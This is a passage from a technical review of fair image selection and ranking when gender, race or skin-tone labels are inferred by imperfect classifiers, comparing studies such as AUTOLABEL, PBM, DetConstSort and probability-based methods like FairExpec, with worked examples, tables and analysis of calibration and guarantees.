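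They suggest this is because, beyond a noise level of about 20%, the program labelled fewer people "Black" but was right about more of them. Eventually it labelled too few to fill the places. Even with random records, the methods beat selection by score alone, which got 0.74. This is probably because the program also inferred race from the scores, and low scores were a sign that a candidate was Black.

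### Women in typically male settings

Work clothes and tools are another source of uneven errors, since a classifier may treat them as signs of a man.

The best evidence that models use such cues comes from *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026). The researchers generated 60 images of faceless or covered figures for each of 15 occupations, and a human reviewer removed any image with visible signs of gender. Three of the four models tested almost never mentioned a gender when asked to describe what the figure was doing.

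The researchers then prompted the models for a one-word label, "male" or "female". All four labeled every firefighter, construction worker, delivery driver and chef "male". One model's output cited a construction worker's high-visibility jacket and drill as signs that the worker was a man.

A classifier with only two labels has to guess one of them for every image, even when gender is unclear. The experiment used artificial images with no true gender, so it cannot give an error rate. Marin-Llobet and colleagues report that models identify gender accurately when it is clearly visible, so forced guesses are probably the greatest problem for people who are far away, facing away from the camera or wearing protective gear. If viewers can't tell those people's gender either, labeling a woman's perceived gender as "man" is more unjustified than wrong, and "unsure" would be a better label.

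The models also guessed "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of US hairdressers are women, so occupational stereotypes alone do not explain their guesses. For that query, women whom a classifier mislabels as men would take places meant for men, and the page would show more women than intended.

Classifiers can also mislabel men as women. Mehrotra and Vishnoi converted a face classifier's scores into probabilities using images from all 96 occupations in Celis and Keswani's dataset. They looked only at the 41 occupations where over 80% of the images showed the same gender. Among images with a 25% to 50% probability of showing a man, people had labelled more than 75% as men. Fixed-label selection would label all of these images as women.

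Men dominate 29 of those 41 occupations, so part of the discrepancy reflects the larger number of men. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since women dominate the other 12. Weak "woman" labels were right less than a quarter of the time in these 41 occupations, compared with more than half the time across all occupations.

To see how errors in both directions can combine, suppose 200 images fit the query "construction worker", 180 of men and 20 of women. Ten of the women are easy to recognise, and the classifier labels them correctly. The other ten wear full working gear, and it labels them all "man". It also labels nine of the men "woman". (These numbers are invented.)

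| On a page of 20 | Without balancing | Equal labelled shares |
|---|---|---|
| Easily recognised women | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Women in full gear | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Men | 18.0 | 14.2 |

The number of women nearly triples, from two to about six, but the number of women in full gear falls by almost half. Women in full gear compete for places in the men's half of the page, which the constraint has made smaller. All of the gain is in women the classifier recognises easily. For this query, they may well include the models in costume that Kay and colleagues found among the results in 2013.

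## What tests on image collections and ranked lists found

Three research teams have tested this kind of balancing on real collections or rankings. Celis and Keswani found that it changed almost nothing in one collection, and that it balanced another but made the results considerably less relevant. Kong and colleagues found that it removed most of the gender imbalance. Ghosh and colleagues found that it improved one ranking and made another less fair. These results are compatible because the classifiers differed greatly in accuracy, and the teams used different targets and groups of different sizes.

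### The Occupations test

Celis and Keswani pooled the images from all 96 occupation searches and selected 50 for each occupation. They used a standard image-recognition network to score each image's relevance by how closely it resembled ten example pictures of the occupation. AUTOLABEL used a classifier to infer gender labels and took half of each set from each label. The classifier was wrong about 30% of the time, and Celis and Keswani scored the selected sets using crowd workers' labels.

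| Selection of 50 images | Anti-stereotypical | Dark-skinned | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own top results | 30% | 16% | 0.48 |
| Most relevant images, no constraint | 35% | 13% | 0.47 |
| AUTOLABEL | 36% | 14% | 0.47 |
| AUTOLABEL-RWD | 35% | 13% | 0.47 |

AUTOLABEL beat Google by six percentage points. Five came from replacing Google's order with the new relevance score, and only one came from the constraint. That one-point gain may be due to chance, since the share varied by about 20 points between occupations. AUTOLABEL-RWD, the version that rewards mixing, did no better than using no constraint.

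On average, the constraint did not make the Occupations results less balanced, but it did not improve them much either. These averages do not support Celis and Keswani's claim, for which they cite the Occupations results, that a pre-trained gender classifier "can further exacerbate the bias". Some occupations may have become less balanced, which an average would hide.

The result is close to the 37% that the error formula predicts for a starting share of 35%.

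The gain is small for two reasons. First, by the formula, the classifier labels 44 of every 100 images as the less common gender before balancing (24.5 correctly and 19.5 incorrectly), so the program swaps only six to reach 50. Second, each swap adds an average of only about 0.37 images of that gender, because only 56% of the images labeled as the less common gender show it, and so do 19% of the images they replace.

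The formula also predicts that occupations will become slightly more alike, which the average doesn't show. Occupations with 10% anti-stereotypical images should rise to about 13%, and those with 60% should fall to about 58%. The measured standard deviation did fall, from 20 percentage points to 17.

AUTOLABEL used no skin-tone labels, and the results for gender and skin tone combined reflect this. Compared with Google's results, the share of fair-skinned people of the less common gender rose from 24% to 31%, while the share of dark-skinned people of the less common gender rose only from 5% to 6%. Most of this also came from the new relevance score, since AUTOLABEL-RWD reached 30% and 5%. (The shares for the four combinations add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out images without usable labels.)

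### Exact balance on CelebA

Celis and Keswani used 19,962 photographs from CelebA and 37 queries, such as "smiling" and "bald". They measured accuracy as the share of selected images that had the queried attribute. In this test, the gender classifier was right 95% of the time.

| Selection of 50 images | Anti-stereotypical | Images that match the query |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant images, no constraint | 8% | 93% |
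| AUTOLABEL | 50% | 80% |
| AUTOLABEL-RWD | 7% | 93% |

The pattern was similar for smaller sets, where AUTOLABEL again had the best gender balance and the worst accuracy. Celis and Keswani conclude that hard constraints do not always give the best results.

Much of the lost accuracy probably comes from queries that nobody should try to balance. Every CelebA image tagged "bald", "goatee", "mustache", "sideburns" or "5 o'clock shadow" shows a man, and nearly every image tagged "heavy makeup" shows a woman. For these six queries, only half the images on a page with equal numbers of women and men can match. If the pages would otherwise match fully, these queries account for about eight of the 13 points lost in average accuracy across all 37 queries.

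For the query "smiling", by contrast, the 50 most relevant images all showed women, but 34% of the smiling people in the dataset are men, so balancing the page should reduce accuracy only slightly. The 13-point loss therefore depends heavily on which queries were in the test.

The perfect balance is also doubtful. According to the paper's appendix, the scores use true gender labels. But a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would be very unlikely to select exactly 25 women and 25 men for all 37 queries. Even if its errors were random, it would mislabel equal numbers of women and men for only about one query in four.

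For "mustache", the classifier's errors would not cancel at all, because the highest-scoring images labelled "female" would show mislabelled men with moustaches. The reported 50% was therefore probably a count of the inferred labels, which AUTOLABEL always splits equally. The real balance was presumably close to 50% for queries like "smiling" and further from it for queries that mostly fit one gender.

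In *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, Jaenich, Moreo and Fabris (2025) address this measurement problem in rankings. They use quantification, a set of methods for estimating a group's total share without relying on each individual label, instead of the usual approach of counting predicted labels. They report better estimates than existing methods across several attributes.

### Better labels for the same images

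Kong and colleagues tested PBM, which adds women and men in pairs, on the same Occupations images and on Kay and colleagues' older results for 45 occupations. CLIP ranked the whole collection for each occupation, and each method selected 100 images. The score was the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women selected, or between the numbers of fair-skinned and dark-skinned people, averaged over all occupations. These counts used the crowd workers' labels, so errors in the inferred labels could not make a selection look more balanced than it was.

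PBM got its own labels in three ways:

- **Single words.** CLIP compared each image with "Man", "Woman" and "Unknown Gender", or with the equivalent terms for skin tone.
- **Extended queries.** CLIP compared each image with the query alone and with versions that began with "Male" or "Female", such as "Male engineer".
- **A trained classifier.** A small network learned gender from labelled pictures in MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. Its F1 score, which combines label precision with the share of each group found, was 92.8%.

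| Average gap per 100 images | Gender, 45 occupations | Gender, 96 occupations | Skin tone, 96 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no balancing | 62 | 36 | 50 |
| CLIP with gender- or skin-related parts removed | 38 | 25 | 41 |
| CLIP retrained to hide gender or skin tone | 23 | 26 | 49 |
| PBM, single words | 10 | 12 | 31 |
| PBM, extended queries | 6 | 4 | 26 |
| PBM, trained classifier | 14 | 12 | 10 |
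| PBM, crowd workers' labels | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the older collection, a gap of 62 means 81 images of one gender and 19 of the other. Extended queries brought the split to about 53 and 47. PBM had a smaller gap than every competing method except on skin tone, where the single-word version did slightly worse than a method based on probabilities.

Extended queries worked best for gender, but for skin tone they left a gap more than twice as large as the trained classifier did. One could not have predicted this ranking from the classifier's 92.8%. The classifier was trained on everyday scenes, and Kong and colleagues caution that its estimates may be less reliable on other kinds of images. They did not deliberately weaken a classifier, but their skin-tone results show how much the balance depends on the labels when everything else stays the same.

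The tests of PBM and AUTOLABEL both used the 96-occupation images and the same crowd labels. PBM reduced the gender gap by 67% to 88%. If the shares that Celis and Keswani measured roughly follow a bell curve, AUTOLABEL reduced the equivalent gap by only about 12%.

Both procedures take equal numbers of images from each label, so their results most likely differed because CLIP's labels were much more accurate than the older classifier's. The tests also differed in page size, relevance score and how they treated images with no visible gender.

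The last of these may make PBM look better than it is, because images with no visible gender do not count towards the gap. Every image in the older collection has a gender label, so this cannot explain the drop from 62 to between 6 and 14.

Later descriptions of PBM can make its labels sound more certain than they are. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (2024) calls the classifier an "oracle", a technical term for a component that supplies the answers, but notes that CLIP itself can fill this role.

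### What balancing cost in relevance

Kong and colleagues measured relevance by recall, the share of an occupation's own Google images that appeared on the page. For the 45 occupations, recall fell from 58% without balancing to 46–50% with PBM. For the 96 occupations, balancing gender lowered recall from 46% to about 42%. PBM with the crowd workers' labels had nearly the same recall (49% and 42%), so the loss came from balancing, not from wrong labels.

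Some of the loss comes from how recall is measured. In Google's results for the 45 occupations, the gap between men and women averaged about 64 images per 100, or 82 of one gender and 18 of the other. A balanced page of 100 can include at most 50 of the 82, along with all 18 of the other gender. The remaining 32 must come from searches for other occupations, and each counts as a miss even if it suits the query, as a picture of a woman at a desk may suit several office jobs.

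Balancing hurt retrieval much more when a query had only one right answer. Kong and colleagues also removed words that reveal gender from the captions in MS-COCO and Flickr30K, a similar collection, then used each caption as a query for the one photograph it belongs to.

| Share of queries that found the right photograph | Without balancing | PBM |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K, in first place | 67.2% | 41.2% |
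| Flickr30K, in the top ten | 93.6% | 92.6% |
| MS-COCO (1,000 images), in first place | 48.2% | 37.3% |
| MS-COCO (1,000 images), in the top ten | 88.0% | 84.8% |

The drop in first place is probably large because one place cannot hold photographs of both genders. PBM has to pick a gender without information about which one the caption described, so it will often pick the wrong one. Ten places have room for both, and the right photograph nearly always stays among them.

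PBM also more than halved the gender gap in the top ten, from 0.36 to 0.16 on Flickr30K and from 0.26 to 0.11 on MS-COCO. This evidence is weaker than the occupation results because the gender labels came from the captions, and because the score kept the direction of each gap, so a page with too many men could offset one with too many women.

In *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval*, Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues (2026) report that Ali and colleagues ran a "male" and a "female" version of each query and merged the top results. This simple approach beat several more sophisticated methods that try to remove gender from the model's descriptions of images. In their own experiments on MS-COCO, Lazzaro and colleagues found that both the model and the mix of people in the collection contribute to unbalanced results, as Kong and colleagues had argued.

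### Simulated rankings

Ghosh and colleagues re-ranked lists of people with DetConstSort, a LinkedIn algorithm, to bring each group's share near the top closer to a target. They measured fairness in two ways. The first measure compares group shares with the target at every depth of the list and gives more weight to the top. The second compares the average attention that members of each group receive, assuming that each place gets 1.5% less attention than the place above it.

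The simulations used three or four racial groups of 1,000 people each, with a random score for each person. Some of the labels were then replaced with wrong ones, so that the share of correct labels ranged from 10% to 100%. The list was re-ranked to a length of 300 with six different sets of target shares, and each setting was run 100 times. Fairness improved as the labels became more accurate, but some re-ranked lists were less fair than the originals.

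The simulations sound more alarming than they are, because the lowest accuracies are worse than guessing. With three groups of equal size, random labels would be right a third of the time. If errors are evenly divided between the other two groups, the formula for a group's average true share becomes

$$\text{true share} = t\,a + (1-t)\,\frac{1-a}{2}$$

where $t$ is the group's target and $a$ is the share of correct labels. One of the targets was 70% Asian, 20% Black and 10% White. Asian people make up 33% of the original list, and with 80% of labels correct, the re-ranking raises this to 59%. With a third correct it stays at 33%, and with 10% correct it falls to about 21%.

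Group shares should therefore get worse on average only when the labels are worse than chance, at least for targets like this one that differ clearly from the original mix. All the groups in the simulations start at the same size, so the results don't cover rare groups, which are a major source of trouble.

### Chess players, founders and equestrians

The three real lists contained 3,251 chess players and 1,115 equestrians, ranked by their sport's official ratings, and 3,308 US startup founders, ranked by funding. The people listed had reported their own gender, and three crowd workers judged each person's race from a photograph. Ghosh and colleagues compared the original order with a re-ranking based on these reference labels and with re-rankings based on inferred labels.

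Only one of the four sets of inferred labels came from pictures, with DeepFace inferring race and gender from a face. The other three each combined Genderize, which infers gender from a first name, with EthCNN, Ethnicolr or NamePrism, which infer race from names.

| List | Original order compared with reference labels | Effect of inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chess players | Much less fair | Results closer to the original order; less fair than it with EthCNN |
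| Founders | Slightly less fair | Mixed effects on small groups |
| Equestrians | Much less fair | Results closer to those with reference labels |

The constraint clearly helped in the equestrian list, despite errors in the labels. The reason it helped there but not in chess is less clear. White women were a small minority among the chess players, especially near the top, so the algorithm had to move people much further to reach the target, and mislabelled men took some of the places meant for women.

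On a set of test faces, DeepFace tended to label women as men and people from minorities as White. Re-ranking the chess players with its labels produced a much less fair order than re-ranking with reference labels, but only EthCNN's labels made the order less fair than the original. EthCNN guesses from names, so the paper's most worrying result comes from errors that have little to do with lighting, pose or hair.

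Among the equestrians, DeepFace's labels improved the overall result but did not correct the underrepresentation of Asian men in the original order. Of the four sets of labels, only NamePrism's did. NamePrism had recognised six of seven Asian men.

Some groups ended up worse off than in the original order, such as the Hispanic chess players whose places went to mislabelled White and Asian men. (The paper's discussion gives this example for the equestrians, but its results describe it for chess.) Other groups gained from labelling errors, as in the equestrian list, where some programs labelled White women as Asian men and the algorithm moved them up so far that White women became overrepresented.

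Among the founders, Hispanic men were already underrepresented. The programs labelled only five people as Hispanic men, and all five were White or Asian, so the constraint could not help the group. Asian women were already overrepresented, but EthCNN and Ethnicolr misclassified some of them as White women or Asian men. Their share then rose further, while the attention they received fell.

These findings rest on very few people. Ghosh and colleagues kept every combination of race and gender that made up at least 1% of a list. A group that makes up 1% is due three of the first 300 places, so adding or removing one person changes its share by a third. The attention measure is even more sensitive at the top, where one person in first place counts as much as four or five people around place 100. The examples show how errors can harm a group, but there are too few to estimate how often this happens.

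Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels in fair ranking unless the labels are "extremely accurate". This seems right for small groups, but it is too strict as a general rule, given the equestrian result and the large improvements that Kong and colleagues measured with imperfect labels.

### Why the results differ

Classifier accuracy explains most of the difference between the two image studies. The table below shows estimates, from the error formula, of the true share of the less common gender on a page where the labels are split equally between two genders. The estimates assume that the error rate is the same for both genders and that errors are unrelated to relevance.

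| Share before balancing | 30% errors | 10% errors | 5% errors | 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 37% | 44% | 47% | 49% |
| 19% | 22% | 35% | 41% | 48% |
| 5% | 7% | 16% | 25% | 42% |

Celis and Keswani started near the first row. In the older collection, Kong and colleagues started near the second, and PBM reached about 43% with the trained classifier, which corresponds to an error rate of roughly 4%. With extended queries it reached 47%, which corresponds to about 1.5%. These figures are rough because each combines many occupations. Still, a classifier with a 4% error rate should have brought AUTOLABEL to about 47%, while one with a 30% error rate would have left PBM at 22%.

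A small accuracy check is not enough to predict such results. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of AI image generators, DeepFace agreed with a human reviewer on the gender of 48 out of 50 generated images. That supports the audit's main finding, since 76.4% of the images carried the label "man" and only very one-sided errors could explain an excess that large. But the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. If the less common gender started at 19%, its share of a page balanced with those labels might be anywhere from 31% to 49%.

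Rare groups, shown in the bottom row, lose far more at the same error rate. Many combinations of race and gender in the ranked lists were probably about that rare or rarer, and race is harder to guess correctly than gender.

How much classifier errors matter also depends on the target. Both image studies aimed for equal shares, a target high enough that even a 30% error rate mostly only weakens the effect of balancing.

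Ghosh and colleagues aimed for each group's share of the population, where even a slight overcount can cost a group places.

The loss of relevance depends mainly on how many suitable images or people each group has. CelebA has no women with moustaches, and the occupation searches returned at most 100 images each, so the programs had to choose poorer matches to give each group an equal share. The ranked lists had thousands of people, and their targets were closer to the existing mix. The average quality of the people at the top hardly changed, whatever labels the algorithm used.

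None of the three teams changed only the classifier's error rate on a real image collection. The closest experiment is the comparison of PBM's three sources of labels, in which the worst source left a skin-tone gap three times as large as the best did. There seems to be no direct replication of any of the tests.

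## Selecting with probabilities in place of fixed labels

Fixed-label selection discards the classifier's scores, whereas Mehrotra and Celis convert them into probabilities and use those to select images. Their method, FairExpec, counts an image with a 51% chance of showing a woman as 0.51 of a woman and 0.49 of a man. The fractions for women add up to the expected number of women on the page, and the balance constraint applies to that number.

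### Limits on the expected count

Let $q_{ig}$ be the probability that image $i$ belongs to group $g$. The rest of the notation is the same as for known labels, with relevance scores $w_i$, choices $x_i$ and limits $L_g$ and $U_g$. The program is to

$$\text{maximise} \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i = n \quad \text{and} \quad L_g - \delta n \le \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_{ig}\, x_i \le U_g + \delta n \ \text{ for every group } g$$

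The middle sum now adds up every selected image's probability of belonging to group $g$, instead of counting the selected members of $g$. The term $\delta n$ is a small allowance, equal to one image on a page of 100 if $\delta$ is 0.01. Without it, the program could reject a page that really has 50 women because its probabilities add up to 49.2.

The probability must account for everything known about the image, including its relevance score, because labels can be less reliable among high-scoring images.

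Even with only two groups, deciding whether any page meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method solves the program exactly and quickly in every case. Mehrotra and Celis prove this by showing that the task includes the old problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

They avoid this difficulty by letting $x_i$ take any value between 0 and 1, so that a page can include part of an image. This linear relaxation is a standard problem that software solves quickly. It always has a best solution with no more partly included images than groups. The last step rounds these up to whole images.

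We can illustrate the procedure by adding invented probabilities to the ten images from the hand-worked example. The page has six places, the target is equal shares, and $\delta$ is zero.

| Image | Relevance | Probability of a woman | Fixed labels | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | in | 1 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.10 | in | 1 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.40 | in | 1 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.90 | in | 1 |
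| E | 0.84 | 0.10 | | 0.24 |
| F | 0.80 | 0.05 | | 0 |
| G | 0.77 | 0.80 | in | 1 |
| H | 0.70 | 0.10 | | 0 |
| I | 0.62 | 0.95 | in | 0.76 |
| J | 0.40 | 0.90 | | 0 |

In effect, the program adds a bonus to each image's relevance score, here about 0.26 times the probability that the image shows a woman, and takes the six highest totals. Images E and I tie for sixth place, so each gets a fraction of it. Rounding up would include both and put seven images on a page meant for six. In their experiments, Mehrotra and Celis instead drew at random in proportion to the fractions, which keeps the page at six. Here, that would pick image I about three times in four. They report similar results with both kinds of rounding.

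The method can also limit several attributes at once, though this can add a few more surplus images. Rounding up adds at most three images for two genders and two skin-tone groups, and at most seven for two genders and the six Fitzpatrick types.

### The two earlier examples again

In the simulation where fixed labels lowered a minority's share from about 40% to 34%, the label "minority" had a precision of 60% and a leakage rate of about 8%. To bring the expected share to 50%, the program has to select about 81 people labelled "minority" and 19 labelled "majority":

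$$0.81 \times 0.60 + 0.19 \times 0.08 = 0.50$$

Under the strictest constraint, the risk difference rose above 0.92, compared with 0.81 without constraints and less than 0.7 with fixed labels. Almost all of the remaining gap from 1 is due to chance. Even if the expected share is exactly half, the number of minority members in a set of 100 typically varies by four or five from one set to the next, which alone lowers the average risk difference to about 0.93.

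In the second example, only 50 of 1,000 images showed women, and half of the "woman" labels were wrong. A page of 100 with an expected 50 women would therefore need nearly 100 images labeled "woman", but the collection has only about 95. The target cannot be met unless $\delta$ is at least 0.025. The closest possible page includes all 95 and shows about 47 or 48 women, nearly twice as many as the 25 with fixed labels.

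But such a page uses every image labelled "woman", however poorly it fits the query. Nearly all the men on it are men the classifier mislabelled as women. If the classifier makes that mistake mostly with blurred pictures or men with long hair, the page will mostly show those men, and a viewer might find it rather odd even though it looks balanced.

These calculations give every image with the same label the same probability, but using each image's own score can produce a better selection. For a page of 20 from the same collection, if all the "woman" labels are equally doubtful, it takes 20 of those images to reach an expected ten women. If some of them have a 90% probability of showing a woman, 11 of these are enough, and the other nine places can go to clear pictures of men.

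The same applies to the example with ten relevant pictures of men, ten equally relevant pictures with a 51% chance of showing a woman and ten irrelevant pictures of women. Fixed labels gave a page of 20 with about five women. The program would keep the ten uncertain pictures and replace five of the men with five pictures known to show women, which would raise the expected number of women to about ten. Balancing a page from this collection therefore requires about half of the pictures of women to be irrelevant to the query.

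### What the guarantee promises

An expected count is an average, and any single page can miss it. Mehrotra and Celis therefore prove a statement about single pages. With $p$ now standing for the number of groups, the following holds with probability at least

$$1 - 4p\,e^{-\delta^2 n/3}$$

The page breaks each group's limits by at most $p + 2\delta n$ images, has at most $p$ images too many, and is at least as relevant in total as the best page that could be chosen with the true labels. It can be this relevant because the program has looser limits and the page may include extra images. In the $p + 2\delta n$ error, $p$ comes from rounding, one $\delta n$ from the allowance in the program, and the other from chance.

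For a page of 100 images and two groups, 95% confidence requires a $\delta$ of about 0.39. The limits can then be off by up to 80 images, so a page meant to show 50 women could show none or 100 without contradicting the theorem. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.05 at the same confidence takes about 6,000 images, and even then the error can be a tenth of the set. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about a page of search results, though it gives a meaningful guarantee for a training set of a million images.

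Actual deviations are much smaller if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one image doesn't change the probability of a mistake on another. The number of women on the page then has a variance of $\sum q_i(1-q_i)$, where $q_i$ is each selected image's probability of showing a woman. The table compares the theorem's bound with the range that would cover about 95% of pages.

| Images selected | Error the theorem allows | Usual error, every image at 50% | Usual error, every image at 5% or 95% |
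|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 80 | 10 | 4 |
| 6,000 | 606 | 76 | 33 |

The theorem's bound is so loose partly because it uses a general inequality that ignores how certain each image's label is. Another textbook inequality, Hoeffding's, would limit the chance error on a page of 100 images to about 14 at the same confidence.

Whether the errors are independent matters more than the choice of inequality. A classifier that treats short hair as a sign of a man will make the same mistake on many images, and one photo shoot can supply dozens of pictures of the same person. If the errors on 100 coin-flip images had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the number of women would rise from 5 to more than 16. The method cannot detect this, because the expected count stays the same.

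### The image-search test

Mehrotra and Celis tested the method on Occupations images from the 41 most one-sided occupations. They first dropped images without a human gender label and those in which a detector found no face. The second step removed 23% of the labelled images, so the test omits some of the people who are hardest to classify. In each of 200 trials, they drew 500 images and selected 100, aiming for equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical images. An image's relevance depended on its position in Google's results.

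| Selection method | Highest risk difference |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.48 |
| Fixed labels | between 0.48 and 0.79 |
| Probabilities by label | 0.79 |
| Probabilities by image | 0.86 |

Fixed labels helped here, consistent with the results for strongly skewed collections in the previous section. The share of anti-stereotypical images on the page rose from about 24% without a constraint to about 43% with a probability for each image.

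The third row is a simpler version of the method, which gives every image labelled "woman" the same probability, the precision of that label. It needs only two error rates and no scores, but it works poorly when errors are linked to relevance. In the simulation of job candidates with unfairly low scores, this version fell to the level of selection with no constraint as the labels got noisier, while the version with a probability for each candidate stayed above 0.94.

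Chance alone would leave a page of 100 images at 0.92 or higher, so a result of 0.86 suggests that some of the probabilities were wrong, as Mehrotra and Celis expected.

Another test used surnames, and the goal was to choose 100 of 1,000 people in equal shares from four racial groups. The risk difference was 0.28 without constraints, 0.70 and 0.79 for two fixed-label methods, 0.84 with probabilities by label, and 0.89 with probabilities by person. The simulation drew each person's race from the same probabilities the program used, so it tested the method under ideal conditions.

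### Calibration in practice

A neural network's scores need to be calibrated before they can be used as probabilities, because a raw score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) defines calibration as agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so roughly 70% of the items given a 70% chance of being positive should turn out positive.

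Mehrotra and Celis calibrated the classifier's scores by binning. They ran the classifier on 4,494 images that people had already labelled and sorted the scores into 20 ranges of equal width. For each range, they calculated the share of images labelled as women and used it as the probability for any image with a score in that range. If 90 of the 150 images in one range were labelled as women, the probability would be 0.6 for every raw score in that range.

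So the method still needs human labels, but only once and for a sample. With about 225 images per range on average, an estimated share near 60% is accurate to within six or seven percentage points. Classifiers tend to give extreme scores, so the middle ranges, where a good estimate matters most, probably hold fewer images. The test images were among those used for calibration, so the probabilities fitted them somewhat better than they would fit new images.

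A bigger problem is that calibration depends on the mix of people in the sample. If the classifier treats women and men the same way everywhere, but the share of women changes from $\pi$ in the sample to $\pi'$ in the results for some query, an image with probability $q$ should get a new probability $q'$:

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to a sample with equal numbers of women and men.

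| Probability of a woman in the sample | For a query with 10% women | For a query with 90% women |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 60% | 14% | 93% |
| 10% | 1% | 50% |

Suppose a program fills a page for the first query with 83 images scored "60%" likely to show a woman and 17 that certainly show men. The scores add up to about 50 women, but the page would show about 12. With 51 images scored "98%", it would show about 43, so the shortfall is much smaller when the scores are confident.

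The calibration for the image-search test covered all 96 occupations, but the test used only 41 of them. Mehrotra and Vishnoi found that most of the weak "woman" labels in those 41 were wrong.

The correction could be applied separately to each query, but this requires an estimate of how many women each query returns. People could label a small sample of images for the most common queries. For the rest, the methods that Jaenich and colleagues use to estimate a group's total share might work. Both approaches assume that the classifier treats pictures of women the same way for every query. That assumption fails when people wear hard hats or surgical masks, and correcting for the mix of people in the results won't fix the resulting errors.

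Probabilities are also harder to estimate for combined groups, such as non-White men. In a test on chess players, Mehrotra and Vishnoi multiplied the probability of a gender by the probability of a race, as if the two were independent, and did not calibrate the result. Of the players with more than a 75% probability of being non-White men, only 31% had that label. For images, multiplying would be risky even with calibrated scores, because gender classifiers have often been less reliable for darker-skinned women. The probability of "woman" would need separate calibration within each skin-tone group, and the smallest groups have the fewest images to calibrate with. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* criticises a related family of methods because they make a prediction for every item, even where the data can't support a calibrated one.

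Probabilities are useful for images without a detectable face, which a fixed-label rule has to skip or label by guessing. Labelling a sample of these images by hand would give an estimate of the share that show women, and each image could then count as that fraction of an image of a woman.

### Ranked lists

Mehrotra and Vishnoi limit the expected count at every depth of a list, much as LinkedIn's algorithms do with labels. Let $R_{ij}$ be 1 if image $i$ is in position $j$. For every group $g$ and every depth $k$, their program requires

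$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le k} q_{ig}\, R_{ij} \le U_{kg}\,(1 + \text{slack}_k)$$

where $U_{kg}$ is the most places the group may take among the first $k$, for example $k/2$.

The slack shrinks with depth, roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$, because chance matters more in a short list. If every image has a 50% chance of showing a woman, the first two will show people of the same gender half the time, whatever the order. No algorithm can prevent this without better information. More generally, Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that no method given only the probabilities can guarantee substantially smaller errors than theirs.

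As with sets, the theory gives a much larger slack than the experiments used. For a list of 25 with two groups and 95% confidence, the formula gives a slack of about 26 times the limit at the last position, so the constraint would exclude nothing. The experiments used a slack of about 1.4% at that position, which the paper describes as a heuristic.

They ranked 25 out of 500 items in three tests, with equal shares as the target. The scores below are a version of the risk difference that combines several ranking depths. The middle column gives the scores for the 2021 method's selection after it is sorted by relevance.

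| Test | Fixed labels | 2021 method, sorted | Limits at every depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | at most 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Occupations images | at most 0.77 | at most 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Chess players, four groups | about 0.61 | at most 0.53 | 0.67 |

In the two tests with real data, the 2021 method did worse than the methods that used fixed labels. It balances the set of 25 as a whole, and sorting that set by relevance probably put the favoured group back at the top. The fixed-label methods applied their limits at every depth, though some of their labels were wrong. In these tests, applying limits at every depth mattered more than using probabilities for results that people read from the top.

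A ranking based on the true labels scored above 0.99 in all three tests. On the artificial data, chance explains essentially the whole gap, because a list of 25 that is balanced on average, with probabilities like those, would score about 0.81. Chance matters less in longer lists, and on the images the score rose from 0.75 for ten places to 0.84 for 30. With ten places, LinkedIn's DetGreedy did just as well using fixed labels. Total relevance was modestly lower than in the ranking based on true labels, by at most 2% on the artificial data, 10% on the images and 4% for the chess players.

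In another experiment, Mehrotra and Vishnoi started from the true labels of the Occupations images and randomly flipped a growing share of them. With no flipped labels, fixed-label ranking scored about 3% higher than the probability-based method. Once a tenth of the labels were wrong, the probability-based method led every competitor by more than 6.8%, and it stayed ahead as the share of wrong labels grew to 40%. The probability-based method therefore starts to do better at some error rate below 10%, at least when errors are random and the program is given their exact rate.

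### Whether balance on average is enough

Ghosh and colleagues raise two objections to algorithms that take uncertainty into account. The first is that such an algorithm achieves fairness only on average over many lists and can't guarantee that any given list is fair. They think this may be acceptable for online dating but unacceptable when a recruiter searches through résumés. They are objecting to the general idea, and mention the 2021 method only as related work.

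"On average" can refer to an average over many pages or to the expected makeup of a single page. A search engine that alternated between pages of men and pages of women would be balanced in the first sense, though no single page would be. Mehrotra and Celis had already raised this problem and ruled it out by applying the constraint to each page. The remaining uncertainty is about the people on a particular page. If the expected number of women in 20 images is ten, the actual number may be eight or 12, but the constraint rules out a selection expected to contain none.

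Fixed-label selection has the same uncertainty, because its labels are no more certain than the probabilities they come from, and its expected count is usually wrong as well. The first objection is therefore a reason to obtain better labels, but hardly a reason to prefer fixed ones.

The difference between the expected and actual number of people from a group matters most for small groups. Suppose a page should include one dark-skinned woman. One image with a probability of 1 meets the limit, and so do ten images with a probability of 0.1 each, but in the second case the page has no dark-skinned woman about 35% of the time. The program will still choose the ten uncertain images if they have higher relevance scores. A designer could discourage this by also capping the variance, $\sum q_i(1-q_i)x_i$, which fits into the same linear program. Mehrotra and Celis don't include such a cap.

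The second objection is about the error rates, which Ghosh and colleagues doubt anyone can bound reliably in practice. They add that an algorithm would have to assume the error rate of the worst-classified group, so that group would determine how many lists it takes for the average to become fair. Using a separate probability for each image avoids a single worst-case rate but doesn't resolve the doubt about measurement. Both theorems assume correct probabilities, and the probabilities were off in both tests with calibrated image scores. The methods still beat fixed labels in those tests, which is encouraging, but the errors came from one classifier on one collection.

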